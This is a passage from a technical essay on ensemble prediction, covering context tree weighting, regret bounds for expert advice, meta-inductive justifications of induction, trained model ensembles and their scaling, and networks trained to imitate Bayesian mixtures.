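| next, if 0 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.952 | 0.857 |

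The rule gives the same result without tracking the weights. The string has three 0s and three 1s, so its KT probability without memory is 5/1024. A 0 followed each 1 and a 1 followed each 0, three times each, so the two contexts each have a KT probability of 5/16, and their product is 100/1024. The average of 5/1024 and 100/1024 is about 0.051, a loss of 4.3 bits. This mixture learns the pattern within a few symbols, while the three coin-like predictors could never learn it.

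### Why so many trees cost so little

At depth 2, the rule multiplies two averages together, one for each value of the last symbol. Multiplying them out gives four products, one for each way of stopping or splitting on the two sides. The tree with no memory makes five. Each further level squares the number of trees and adds one, so, as Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, list them, the numbers for depths 0 to 5 are 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. At depth 10 there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸¹ trees. (Paulichen and Freguglia (2026), in *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors*, give the exponent as 217, but their own formula yields 181.)

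When a new symbol arrives, only the contexts that match the recent past need updating. There is one of each length from 0 to D, so the work per symbol is proportional to D + 1. At depth 10, eleven small updates replace about 10¹⁸¹ separate predictions. This works because the trees share parts (for example, every tree that has the context 01 as one of its groups uses the same two counters for it) and because changing how a tree handles contexts after a 1 does not affect its predictions after a 0.

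The starting weights must also have this structure. In CTW, a tree's weight is the probability that fair coin flips would build it, where one flip at each context above the maximum depth decides whether to stop or split. Arbitrary weights over trees allow no such shortcut, and statisticians have to approximate the sum by random sampling. Paulichen and Freguglia explain this limit, and they keep the calculation exact for a wider family of weights, in which each context has its own weight and a tree's weight is proportional to the product of these weights over its groups.

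The coin flips give small trees more weight. At depth 4, the tree with no memory adds 1 bit of regret, and no tree adds more than 15. Willems and colleagues show that all 677 trees can also be given equal weight, adding 9.4 bits each, by changing the probability of stopping at each level. Equal weights reduce the regret for larger trees but make the ensemble slower to settle on a small one.

Against any tree, with the best coin for each of its groups, CTW's regret on every string of n symbols is at most

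(cost of the tree) + g × (½ log₂(n/g) + 1) bits

where g is the number of groups and n is at least g. For the tree with the groups 1, 10 and 00, a maximum depth of 3 and 10,000 symbols, this is 5 + 20.6 = 25.6 bits, or less than 0.003 bits per symbol. Little improvement is possible, since the bound matches a limit that Jorma Rissanen proved in 1984 for the average performance of any method.

CTW runs efficiently, but its class is narrower than M's. For example, a short program can print the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), so M's total loss on this sequence is finite. But in the long run, 0 and 1 follow every context of a given length equally often, so CTW loses about one bit per symbol. Increasing the depth does not help, because the sequence's regularity comes from the counting.

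### Compression results and current use

CTW was among the best general predictors of its time. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2004) compared predictors by their log loss on text, music and proteins. Extending the KT estimate directly to a large alphabet works badly, so the best version of CTW breaks the choice of a character into a series of yes-or-no questions and runs a separate CTW predictor on each. Its loss on text was 3.02 bits per character, compared with 3.03 for prediction by partial matching, which uses the longest context it has seen and falls back on shorter ones. LZ78, a classic dictionary method, had a loss of 3.76. The near-tie between CTW and partial matching suggests that for ordinary text, an exact average over all the trees predicts little better than a good rule of thumb for choosing the context.

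Neural networks have since overtaken these methods on text. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) describes how large language models with arithmetic coding compress text and images significantly better than the previous best lossless methods. These models first learn from enormous amounts of other text, whereas CTW needs no prior training and has a proven bound for every string.

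Researchers now use CTW mainly for measurement. *Beyond Typical Strings* (2026) uses its total log loss to measure a string's complexity, and notes that CTW is slower in practice than the Lempel-Ziv family, which includes LZ78. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) uses CTW to score data in a statistical estimate. *bacontrees* (2026) is an R package for fitting context trees.

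Franca and Tong's *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) uses CTW to test language models that generate text by gradually refining noise. Such text is usually scored by how well another language model predicts it, but a program that cycles through the 400 most common word fragments matched the best trained models on this score. Franca and Tong therefore fit one CTW predictor to real text and another to generated text, and measure how many extra bits each needs to encode the other's text. This comparison detects the program's meaningless text without relying on what any neural network has learned.

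### Prediction with expert advice

Ensembles can also combine predictors of very different kinds. *Nacrith* (2026), a text compressor, blends a language model with statistics on short word sequences, and shifts weight towards whichever predicts the current document better. The theory behind such blends is called prediction with expert advice. An expert is any source of forecasts, such as a program, a person or another ensemble. As with a mixture, the aim is low regret against the best expert, whatever the data.

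Copying whichever expert has done best so far can fail badly. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers two experts, one of whom always predicts 0 and the other always 1. A forecaster who must give a definite guess can be wrong in every round if the data always contradict her, while one of the two experts is right at least half the time. Averaging the forecasts avoids this. In the standard method, the weight of expert i is proportional to

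e^(−η Lᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the expert's total loss so far and η, the learning rate, sets how strongly the weights react to losses. For log loss, measured with natural logarithms, e^(−Lᵢ) is the probability that expert i gave to the data. With η = 1 and equal starting weights, the method is therefore the Bayesian mixture.

The same calculation shows why log loss is special. Take the average of e^(−η Lᵢ) over the N experts, then take minus its logarithm and divide by η. The result exceeds the best expert's loss by at most (ln N)/η, by the argument that bounds the regret of a mixture. Under log loss with η = 1, this number is exactly the forecaster's own loss, so her regret never exceeds ln N, or log₂ N bits. For a loss between 0 and 1, her own loss can be up to η/8 higher in each round, provided that the loss of an averaged forecast is never more than the average of the losses. After T rounds her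 regret is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

Raising η shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. The best choice of η limits the regret to √(T (ln N)/2), as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show. With 1,024 experts, this limit is about 186 after 10,000 rounds and 1,862 after a million, while the limit under log loss stays at 10 bits. The limit per round still falls, from 0.019 to 0.0019, so in the long run the forecaster does about as well per round as the best expert under either loss.

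For some losses, regret must grow with √T. Suppose the data are fair coin flips and the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Every forecast then has an expected loss of ½, so any forecaster's expected total over 10,000 flips is 5,000. But one side usually comes up more often by chance, so the better of the experts "always 0" and "always 1" loses about 40 less on average. Squared error behaves more like log loss. Its regret can stay below a constant multiple of ln N, because a suitable way of combining the experts removes the extra loss in each round.

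### When the best expert changes

A Bayesian mixture adapts slowly after a long run of similar data. Suppose it contains the 0.1 and 0.9 predictors with equal weights, and the data are 1,000 ones followed by 1,000 zeros. By the end, each member has lost 3,474 bits, and so has the mixture. Someone who switched from the 0.9 predictor to the 0.1 predictor halfway through would have lost only 304 bits.

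We can treat each such schedule as a member of a larger ensemble. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ schedules here, but two weights are enough to average over them. After the usual update at step t, each predictor gives up a share of about 1/t of its weight, which goes in equal parts to the others. Veness and colleagues show that if a schedule switches m times among N predictors, the regret against it after n symbols is at most

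(m + 1)(log₂ N + log₂ n) bits

For the schedule with one switch, this is about 24 bits, so the total loss is at most 328 bits instead of 3,474. The method recovers quickly because the 0.1 predictor still has a weight of about a thousandth when the zeros begin, and four zeros are enough to put it ahead. In the plain mixture, its weight has fallen to about 9^(−1,000) by then. When no switch is needed, the limit on regret against a single predictor is higher with this method, at about 12 bits instead of 1. Researchers in several fields found versions of this idea, including the Fixed-Share algorithm of 1998.

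Veness and colleagues also put switching inside CTW, where it replaces the fixed average between stopping and splitting at each context. Deep contexts have little data at first but may become the better choice later, and switching lets the preference change accordingly. The computation per symbol is still proportional to depth, and the modified method consistently compressed better than CTW on the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of test files.

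### Experts that may abstain

Some experts make useful predictions only on certain occasions. For example, each group in a context tree predicts only when the recent symbols match its context. An ensemble can include such experts by averaging only the active experts' predictions and leaving the total weight of the inactive ones unchanged.

Under log loss, the ensemble's total loss over the rounds in which an expert is active is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that expert's, where w is the expert's starting weight. To prove this, we can treat an expert that abstains as having made the same prediction as the whole ensemble. This doesn't change the ensemble's prediction, and the ensemble's regret relative to that expert is zero in that round. The usual bound on regret over all rounds therefore applies to the rounds in which the expert was active.

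Letting experts abstain solves the problem of predicting selected bits for any rule that the ensemble includes. In the copying pattern, each even bit repeats the one before it. An expert with a starting weight of one half can predict the even bits by this rule and abstain on the odd bits. The ensemble's total loss on the even bits is then at most 1 bit, whatever the odd bits are. M has no such guarantee, because its members cannot abstain.

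### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used these regret bounds to defend induction. David Hume argued that the past success of induction cannot justify relying on it in future, because that reasoning is itself inductive. Hans Reichenbach replied in the 1930s that induction will succeed if any method can. But this is not true of the rule he had in mind, which projects observed frequencies into the future. A sequence without stable frequencies may still have a pattern that another method predicts perfectly.

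Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, argues for induction in two steps, using meta-induction, which weights competing methods of prediction by their success so far. The first step is a mathematical result: regret bounds show that meta-induction does nearly as well as the best available method, whatever the data. The second step is the empirical observation that ordinary induction about events has the best record so far, so meta-induction favours it now. This avoids Hume's circle because the first step assumes nothing about nature.

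Sterkenburg points out that the argument needs bounds that hold at finite times. If success in the long run were enough, a method could make any predictions for the first million rounds, then copy a good forecaster, and still count as successful. Every prediction for tomorrow would then come from some successful method. The regret bounds rule this out because they limit the excess loss at every point in time.

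In the published version, Sterkenburg (2019) concludes that the argument comes "remarkably close to its grand aim", with two qualifications. The first is that induction must have been significantly more successful than its rivals. He identifies induction with the scientific method and its rivals with practices such as consulting horoscopes. Suppose there are 1,000 rivals, and the cumulative log loss of science is 10 bits lower than that of each rival. With equal starting weights, science then has about 51% of the weight, and if the rivals agree, they can pull the combined forecast far from the scientific one. If the difference is 20 bits, science has 99.9% of the weight.

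The second qualification is that the argument justifies following science only for now, because a rival may do better in future. Schurz has since tried to extend the justification from single predictions to generalisations. Henderson's *Crossing Levels* (2023) disputes the second step, the transfer from meta-induction to ordinary induction. This step is the weaker part of the argument, because the mathematics supports the combined forecast, and it supports a single method only while that method dominates the weights.

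The remaining challenge is choosing which methods to include, since people keep inventing new ones. In a follow-up, Sterkenburg argues that the defence needs a form of optimality that can cope with a growing pool. Under log loss, abstention partly achieves this. A method proposed in round 500 can count as an expert that abstained for 499 rounds, and the bound then covers it from round 500 onwards. But the forecaster must reserve some weight for each newcomer, and because the weights add up to at most 1, the guarantees for later arrivals become weaker without limit. She could instead include every computable method from the start, but by Putnam's argument no computable forecaster could then have finite regret against all of them.

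## Ensembles of separately trained models

A forecaster who follows expert advice is given a list of experts. People who build ensembles in machine learning often have only one data set and one training method, so they have to create the members. The usual methods vary in how they make the members' predictions differ and how they combine those predictions.

### Five ways to make an ensemble

Bagging, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains each member on a different random sample of the data. Given 1,000 examples, it builds each sample by drawing one example at random 1,000 times, putting it back after each draw. A sample therefore contains about 632 different examples on average, some of them several times. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' predictions, or a majority vote if the task is to choose a class. The members are typically decision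 trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions about the input, such as whether a patient is over 50. A large tree can capture fine detail, but a few unusual examples can change it completely. Averaging trees trained on many samples reduces the influence of those examples.

Trees grown from overlapping samples still tend to split the data in the same ways and make the same mistakes. Random forests, which Breiman introduced in 2001, reduce this similarity by restricting each split to a few randomly chosen input features, although this may make the individual trees less accurate.

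Boosting trains its members one after another. It fits each new member mainly to the examples that the earlier ones predicted badly, so even very crude members, such as decision trees with a single split, can together predict accurately. The final prediction is usually a weighted sum of the members' predictions.

Stacking can combine models of different kinds, such as a decision tree, a linear regression and a neural network. It records what each model predicts for examples withheld from its training, then chooses the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate on those examples. If it chose the weights using the training examples instead, it would favour models that had memorised them.

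A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks with the same design, each trained on the whole data set. Each network starts with different random parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and processes the examples in a different order, so the networks reach different solutions. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes the usual way to combine them, which is to average their probabilities with equal weight, and notes that time and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks.

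In *Ensembles in machine learning*, Mattei finds it odd that deep ensembles generally outperform bagged networks. A plausible reason is that random initialization already makes the networks differ, so withholding a third of the examples from each one reduces accuracy and adds little diversity. Mattei also notes that random forests and boosted trees still outperform deep learning on tabular data.

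### Why an average can beat its members

Suppose three forecasters predict temperatures of 16, 18 and 23 degrees for tomorrow, and the actual temperature is 20. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 9, or 9.67 on average. The average forecast is 19 degrees, with a squared error of 1. Two of the forecasts are too low and one is too high, so their errors partly cancel when averaged.

Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby described this effect exactly in 1994. Let fᵢ be member i's prediction, wᵢ its weight, f̄ the weighted average and y the true value, with weights that add up to 1. We can split each member's error, fᵢ − y, into (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y). Squaring and averaging gives

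Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − y)² = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2 (f̄ − y) Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

The last sum is zero because f̄ is the average of the fᵢ. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − y)² = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's squared error is the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is their average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction. For the three forecasters, the average squared error is 9.67 and the disagreement is 8.67, so the ensemble's squared error is 1. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote about neural networks, but Shalizi's *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (2006) points out that almost nothing in their paper depends on that. The derivation holds for any set of predictions, even if no member is true.

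The formula compares the ensemble with its average member, not its best one. If the forecasters had said 24, 26 and 31, their disagreement would still be 8.67, but the average forecast would have a squared error of 49, because all three would be too high and averaging cannot remove an error that all the members share. The forecaster who said 24 would do much better, with a squared error of 16.

Deliberately making members disagree does not necessarily help either, because it can also increase their individual errors. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried a training penalty that pushed ensemble members apart. Disagreement rose at every model size, but the members' own losses rose too, which largely cancelled the gain.

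### The same argument for log loss

For many other losses, the ensemble is still at least as good as its average member. A loss L is convex if its graph never bends downwards. For such losses, Jensen's inequality says that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses:

L(Σ wᵢ fᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ L(fᵢ)

Squared error, absolute error and log loss are all convex.

Log loss also has an exact formula like Krogh and Vedelsby's, provided we average the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. With N members that give symbol a the probabilities qᵢ(a), the combined prediction is

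q(a) = (1/Z) × (q₁(a) × … × q_N(a))^(1/N)

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking minus the logarithm shows that the ensemble's loss is the members' average loss minus log₂(1/Z). Z is never more than 1, and it depends only on the predictions, so the gain is the same whichever symbol occurs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use this gain to measure disagreement between language models.

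For example, suppose two predictors assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 to the next symbol being 1. Averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and normalizing gives 0.75, and the loss is 0.16 bits below the members' average whether the next symbol is 0 or 1. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives 0.7, and the loss is below the members' average by 0.06 bits if the symbol is 1 and 0.42 bits if it is 0.

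### When another member helps

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, prove that adding a member to an ensemble does not increase its expected loss if the loss is convex and the members are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. An ensemble beating its average member does not by itself guarantee this. The members of bagged ensembles, random forests and deep ensembles are exchangeable.

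The proof uses the fact that the average of K predictions is also the average of the predictions of the K smaller ensembles that each leave out one member. Leaving out each of the three forecasters in turn gives pairs with average forecasts of 17, 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, and the average of these is again 19. By Jensen's inequality, the full ensemble's loss is at most the average loss of the smaller ones. The squared error is 9.67 for an average single forecaster, 3.17 for an average pair and 1 for all three. Two of the pairs have a squared error of only 0.25, so a lucky choice of members can beat the full ensemble.

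Adding a member can make an ensemble worse even when every member is equally good on average. If the first two members are independent and the third is a copy of the first, the first member's errors count twice. For squared error, the part of the loss that comes from random variation between members then rises from 0.50 to 0.56 of a single member's. The theorem also doesn't cover boosting, because each member depends on the ones before it. Mattei and Garreau recommend weighted averages for such ensembles.

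Classification error, the share of wrong answers, is not convex. The Marquis de Condorcet studied the simplest case in 1785, a majority vote among independent jurors. If each juror is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.648 for three jurors and 0.753 for eleven. If each is right with probability 0.4, these figures fall to 0.352 and 0.247. Even when each juror is right with probability 0.6, adding a fourth juror to the first three lowers the probability of a correct verdict from 0.648 to 0.475 if a tie counts as an error.

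Mattei and Garreau prove a similar result for trained ensembles, under conditions that exclude this problem with ties. The expected error on an example eventually falls with each added member if an infinitely large ensemble would classify the example correctly, and eventually rises if that ensemble would give the correct class the lowest score. For smooth nonconvex losses, the direction of this change depends on whether the loss curves upwards or downwards at the infinite ensemble's prediction.

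They tested this by classifying images of skin lesions as melanoma or benign growths. Each ensemble member was the same network with a different random set of units switched off. As the ensemble grew, its log loss on the 443 test images fell steadily, but its accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on the others. This fits Mattei's observation that neural network ensembles improve log loss more impressively than accuracy.

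### Diminishing returns

Suppose every member's prediction has the same variance, and any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of an average of N members, as a fraction of a single member's variance, is then

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

| Members | Variance if ρ = 0.3 | Variance if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.314 | 0.118 |
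| No limit | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Whatever the correlation, five members achieve 80% of the possible reduction and ten achieve 90%. This agrees well with the 2017 study that popularised deep ensembles, which found a significant improvement with five networks and little more beyond ten, according to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*.

With a correlation of 0.3, going from five members to fifty takes ten times the computation and lowers the variance from 0.44 to 0.314. Keeping five members but reducing the correlation to 0.1 lowers it to 0.28. Random forests can therefore benefit from making the individual trees slightly worse to make them less alike.

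Members that share part of their training take less compute but are more alike. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained language models together up to some point and then separately on the remaining text in different orders. By their fitted formula, members that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models. Extrapolated to members that separate for only the last tenth of training, the formula gives a reduction of about 82%. Attaching small trainable additions to a shared, partly trained network takes even less compute, but it reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with continuing to train all the parameters from the same point.

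### Settling on one member or continuing to combine

The universal ensemble also averages its members, but its weights follow Bayes' rule, so they tend to concentrate on the members with the lowest loss as data accumulate. Equal averaging and stacking can keep using several members indefinitely. Minka drew this distinction with his three overlapping circles, and it is the main difference between the universal ensemble and most trained ensembles.

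Bayesian weights can quickly concentrate on one model, even when every model in the ensemble is wrong. Suppose two language models start with equal weight, and one has a loss 0.01 bits lower per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. After 1,000 tokens, about two pages of text, the difference adds up to 10 bits, and the better model has about 1,000 times the weight of the other. The mixture then predicts almost exactly as the better model does, so averaging the two no longer helps.

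Combining separately trained models can reduce loss substantially. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters on a small fixed set of web text. Their best single model of this size had a loss of 3.57 nats per token (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Eight models of the same size, combined by averaging their log probabilities, had a loss of 3.32. A Bayesian mixture of the eight models cannot have a lower loss on a whole text than its best member. If that member is about as good as the best single model, the mixture's total loss over 10,000 tokens would be about 3,600 bits higher than that of the averaged prediction.

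Equal averaging does worse than a Bayesian mixture when one member is right. For example, an ensemble predicting the string 0101… might have three members that always assign 1 a probability of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, and a fourth that predicts strict alternation with certainty. Their equal average always gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.625, so it loses 0.68 bits on every symbol. A Bayesian mixture of the same four that starts with equal weights loses at most 2 bits in total.

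With enough data, stacking can handle both cases. On the alternating string, it puts all the weight on the alternating predictor. If the data are independent and a 1 has probability 0.7, its weights give an average prediction of 0.7. But if several members are nearly equally good, equal weights may do just as well, and they don't need data to fit.

The universal ensemble can handle both cases as well, because it already includes such averages among its members, unlike an ensemble of eight networks.

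### One large model or several small ones

Five networks take five times as much computation as one, so a fair comparison gives the single network the same total computation. Some theoretical results suggest that the single network should then predict better. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified network in which only the last layer learns and the rest computes random features of the input. They prove that, for a fixed total number of features, one large model has a lower expected squared error than any ensemble, provided that each model uses the best penalty on large parameters. When they tested this on a two-class image classification task, dividing 1,024 features among more models always increased the lowest achievable error.

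An ensemble differs little from a single larger model when each member has many more features than there are training examples. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) prove that without a regularization penalty, an infinite ensemble of such models makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. Finite ensembles also come close to single models with the same total number of features. They cite a 2022 study of ordinary image networks in which an ensemble's predictions correlated strongly with those of a single wider network.

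Real networks learn their own features, so these theorems may not apply to them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two or three language models with larger single models, using several public model families and their own small character-level models. Some comparisons matched the total number of parameters and the training data, and others matched the total training computation. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model.

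The gap generally shrank as the models grew, because disagreement falls more slowly with size than loss does. For the Qwen3 models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the avoidable part of the loss by about 43%. Disagreement between these models and Qwen2.5 models of similar size falls by only about 24%. If these trends continue, ensembles will eventually beat single models that use the same amount of compute. Some already do on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, where the members disagree more. For ordinary text, this is an extrapolation, and the size at which ensembles would overtake single models is uncertain because no one knows exactly how much of the loss is unavoidable.

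Ensembles do better when training text is scarce and has to be reused many times. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on the same 100 million tokens for up to 40 passes. An ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than a single model twice as wide, with the same total parameter count and training budget. Across six member sizes, the advantage of four-member ensembles ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 nats.

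After enough passes over the data, a single model starts to fit chance details of its training, and its loss on new text rises. Some of this error differs from model to model, and averaging E models divides that part by about E. The ensemble can therefore train for longer before its loss starts to rise. But none of the models in this comparison used weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps parameters small and limits overfitting, so better training of the larger model may remove part of the ensemble's advantage.

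Kim and colleagues did tune this penalty, and the best value for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. They estimated that, with 200 million tokens of training text, the loss of single models would approach 3.43 nats per token as the models grew. The loss of ensembles of 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34 as more models were added, or 3.27 with settings chosen for the ensemble. Three such models, with 900 million parameters in total, already did better than 3.43, while the fitted curve for single models gives about 3.49 at that size. The training compute was not quite equal, because the 300-million-parameter models were trained for 16 passes over the text and the best single models with 600 million or more parameters for only eight. Better regularisation therefore does not remove the advantage of ensembles here, but the advantage might be smaller at equal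 training compute.

The members also have to be large enough. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models approached a limit worse than 3.43, so no number of them would match the best large single model. Increasing both the size and the number of members gave the lowest estimated limit, 3.17.

Kim and colleagues also tested the approach by further training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One model answered 35.8% of questions correctly, averaged over three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight answered 40.6%. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens, using an earlier team's settings, reached 39.2%. The ensemble therefore made up for having less data, but running it takes eight times as much computation as running one model.

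Language models can also work together without averaging their probabilities. *Diversity over Scale* (2026) used five language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters to improve programs for 21 machine learning competitions. The ensemble's final programs were 25.4% better than those of the average small model, 16.7% better than those of Llama 3.3 70B, and 7.1% worse than those of a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. They were also 5.8% better than those of the best small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, but this difference was not statistically significant. Llama 3.3 improved the starting program about as much as the average small model did, so outperforming it is weak evidence for ensembles. The main benefit of the ensemble was that it didn't require knowing beforehand which small model was best.

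### Does a good ensemble violate Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. One version is that, of two models that fit the training data equally well, the simpler one should predict better. In a 1999 paper on the razor's role in machine learning, Pedro Domingos argued that the success of ensembles counts against this version. He accepted that simple models are desirable in themselves, for instance because people can understand them.

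An ensemble of trees seems to contradict the idea that simpler models predict better. If 100 trees each have ten possible answers, a single tree that computes their average could need as many as 10¹⁰⁰ answers. By that measure, the ensemble is far more complex than any of its members, yet it often predicts better.

One reply is that this is a poor measure of complexity. The 100 trees have only 1,000 answers between them, and very few trees with 10¹⁰⁰ answers are averages of 100 small ones. A short program can also produce the whole ensemble from the training data.

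A mixture can also favour simplicity through its weights, as the universal semimeasure does. Context tree weighting gives half of its starting weight to the single tree with no memory, however many other trees it averages over. A mixture can therefore have many members and still follow Occam's razor, if the razor is a rule for choosing starting weights.

This reply does not explain why random forests work, since they usually weight large trees equally, with no explicit preference for small ones. They predict well because the trees' errors partly cancel. Domingos is therefore right that a smaller model need not predict better, but his argument does not count against giving simpler hypotheses more weight before seeing the data.

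## Single networks trained to imitate an ensemble

A single network can sometimes make the same predictions as an ensemble without running any of its members. To train it, we draw one of the ensemble's environments at random according to the starting weights, draw a sequence from that environment, and train the network to minimize its log loss on each symbol given the earlier ones. We then repeat this with newly drawn environments. This is a form of meta-learning, because the network must infer from each sequence what kind of environment produced it.

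Suppose we generate a million sequences of six symbols from the three predictors that always give a 1 the probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, choosing one predictor at random for each sequence. About 32,300 sequences begin with 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and about 24,900 of those continue with another 1. That share is 0.770, the same as the mixture's prediction after these five symbols. To get a low log loss on such data, a network must give the next 1 a probability of about 0.770, even though the data doesn't include the three predictors or their weights.

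### Why log loss leads to the mixture

Suppose the starting weights add up to 1. A string x of n symbols then appears in the training data with probability Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x), which is ξ(x), the mixture's probability for x. If the network gives the string the probability q(x), its expected total log loss is

L(q) = Σₓ ξ(x) × (−log₂ q(x))

where the sum runs over all strings of length n. Adding and subtracting log₂ ξ(x) splits it into two parts:

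L(q) = Σₓ ξ(x) × (−log₂ ξ(x)) + Σₓ ξ(x) × log₂(ξ(x)/q(x))

The first sum is the mixture's own expected loss, which training cannot change. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is never negative, because ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. If every string has positive probability, setting z = q(x)/ξ(x) gives

Σₓ ξ(x) × ln(ξ(x)/q(x)) ≥ Σₓ (ξ(x) − q(x)) = 1 − 1 = 0

Equality requires q(x) = ξ(x) for every string x, which makes the next-symbol probabilities equal too, since they are ratios of string probabilities. So the loss is lowest exactly when the network's predictions match those of the Bayesian mixture. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) credit this result to Pedro Ortega and colleagues and add that it assumes the network can represent the mixture and training can find it.

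The second sum in L(q) is the approximation gap, written η (not the learning rate, which uses the same letter). It is the network's expected log loss minus that of the exact mixture, in bits. Errors after rare beginnings add little to it. If a network gives a 1 probability 0.7 after 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, instead of the mixture's 0.77, its expected loss on that symbol is 0.018 bits higher. Only about 3% of sequences begin that way, so the error adds 0.0006 bits to η.

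The gap is also an average over environments drawn from the prior. Genewein and colleagues include it in a formula for the loss in one environment, but the formula holds only on average over those environments. In a single environment, the network may do better than the mixture. It may also do far worse than η suggests if the environment has a small weight, as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves.

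### Paying for the ensemble in training

Each training sequence requires running only one member of the ensemble. After training, each prediction takes one pass through the network, however many members the ensemble has. The network's parameters then stay fixed, so it adapts to a new sequence only through its internal activity, which must keep track of whatever the mixture's prediction depends on. For the coin-like predictors, that is the number of 0s and 1s so far. Genewein and colleagues describe an early experiment in which researchers matched a trained network's internal states to these counts.

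Training can replace much of a chess engine's search. In another experiment that Genewein and colleagues review, researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict how the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluates a position. Stockfish looks many moves ahead, whereas the network evaluates a position in a single pass. After training on 530 million positions, the network played strongly without any explicit search. Memorisation cannot explain this, because most of the test positions were new. Even with 270 million parameters, the network did not fully match Stockfish.

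The method also has the drawback that a network can learn only from the environments that happen to be drawn, whereas the exact mixture gives every member its proper weight, however small. An environment with weight 2^(−40) comes up about once in a trillion draws, so it will almost certainly never appear among 64 million training sequences. The network can then predict it well only by generalising from other environments.

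### Networks trained on random programs

If the environments are random programs for a universal machine, the target of training is the mixture M. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this with a cut-off version of M. They compared transformers with several recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. These included the widely used LSTM and two designs with an added stack or tape for storing symbols. They built each design in three sizes and trained each network for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, a total of 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols.

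They used three sources of data:

- Random context trees of depth up to 24, drawn with the starting weights of context tree weighting (CTW). CTW computes the exact mixture here, so it shows the best possible average loss.
- Fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. Each network trained on all of them together.
- The outputs of random programs in a small universal language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps.

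On the context trees, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched CTW's average regret on 6,000 new sequences. In an example sequence from the paper, the transformer's predictions and CTW's almost coincide. The number of trees of depth up to 24 has almost three million digits, so the networks clearly did not learn the trees one by one. Half the randomly drawn trees have no memory, which makes many test sequences easy, but the networks did about equally well at every tree depth. They had more trouble with contexts of medium length.

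This experiment tests whether training can find the mixture, but it does not show that a network saves computation. CTW needs only 25 small updates per symbol at this depth, which is much less computation than a six-layer transformer needs. Imitation saves the most computation when the ensemble has no shortcut like CTW, but then the exact answer is usually unavailable for comparison.

The random programs are such a case. Nobody can calculate M's loss on their outputs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper limit. For each sequence, they took the program that had produced it, removed the instructions that had no effect, and counted log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, for each remaining instruction. A program with 50 remaining instructions gives a limit of about 140 bits. Every type of network had a lower average loss than this limit, although the networks never saw the programs.

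That is a real achievement but weak evidence that the networks are close to M. Many different programs can print the same output, and M adds up their probabilities, so its own loss may be far below the limit, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call "rather loose". The data were also mostly simple, since only about 0.02% of random programs printed anything irregular. The team found a way to draw programs that raised this share to 2.5%. The new method preserves universality, by a theorem close to the one Sterkenburg had proved for biased coins. The team had not yet retrained its networks on the richer data.

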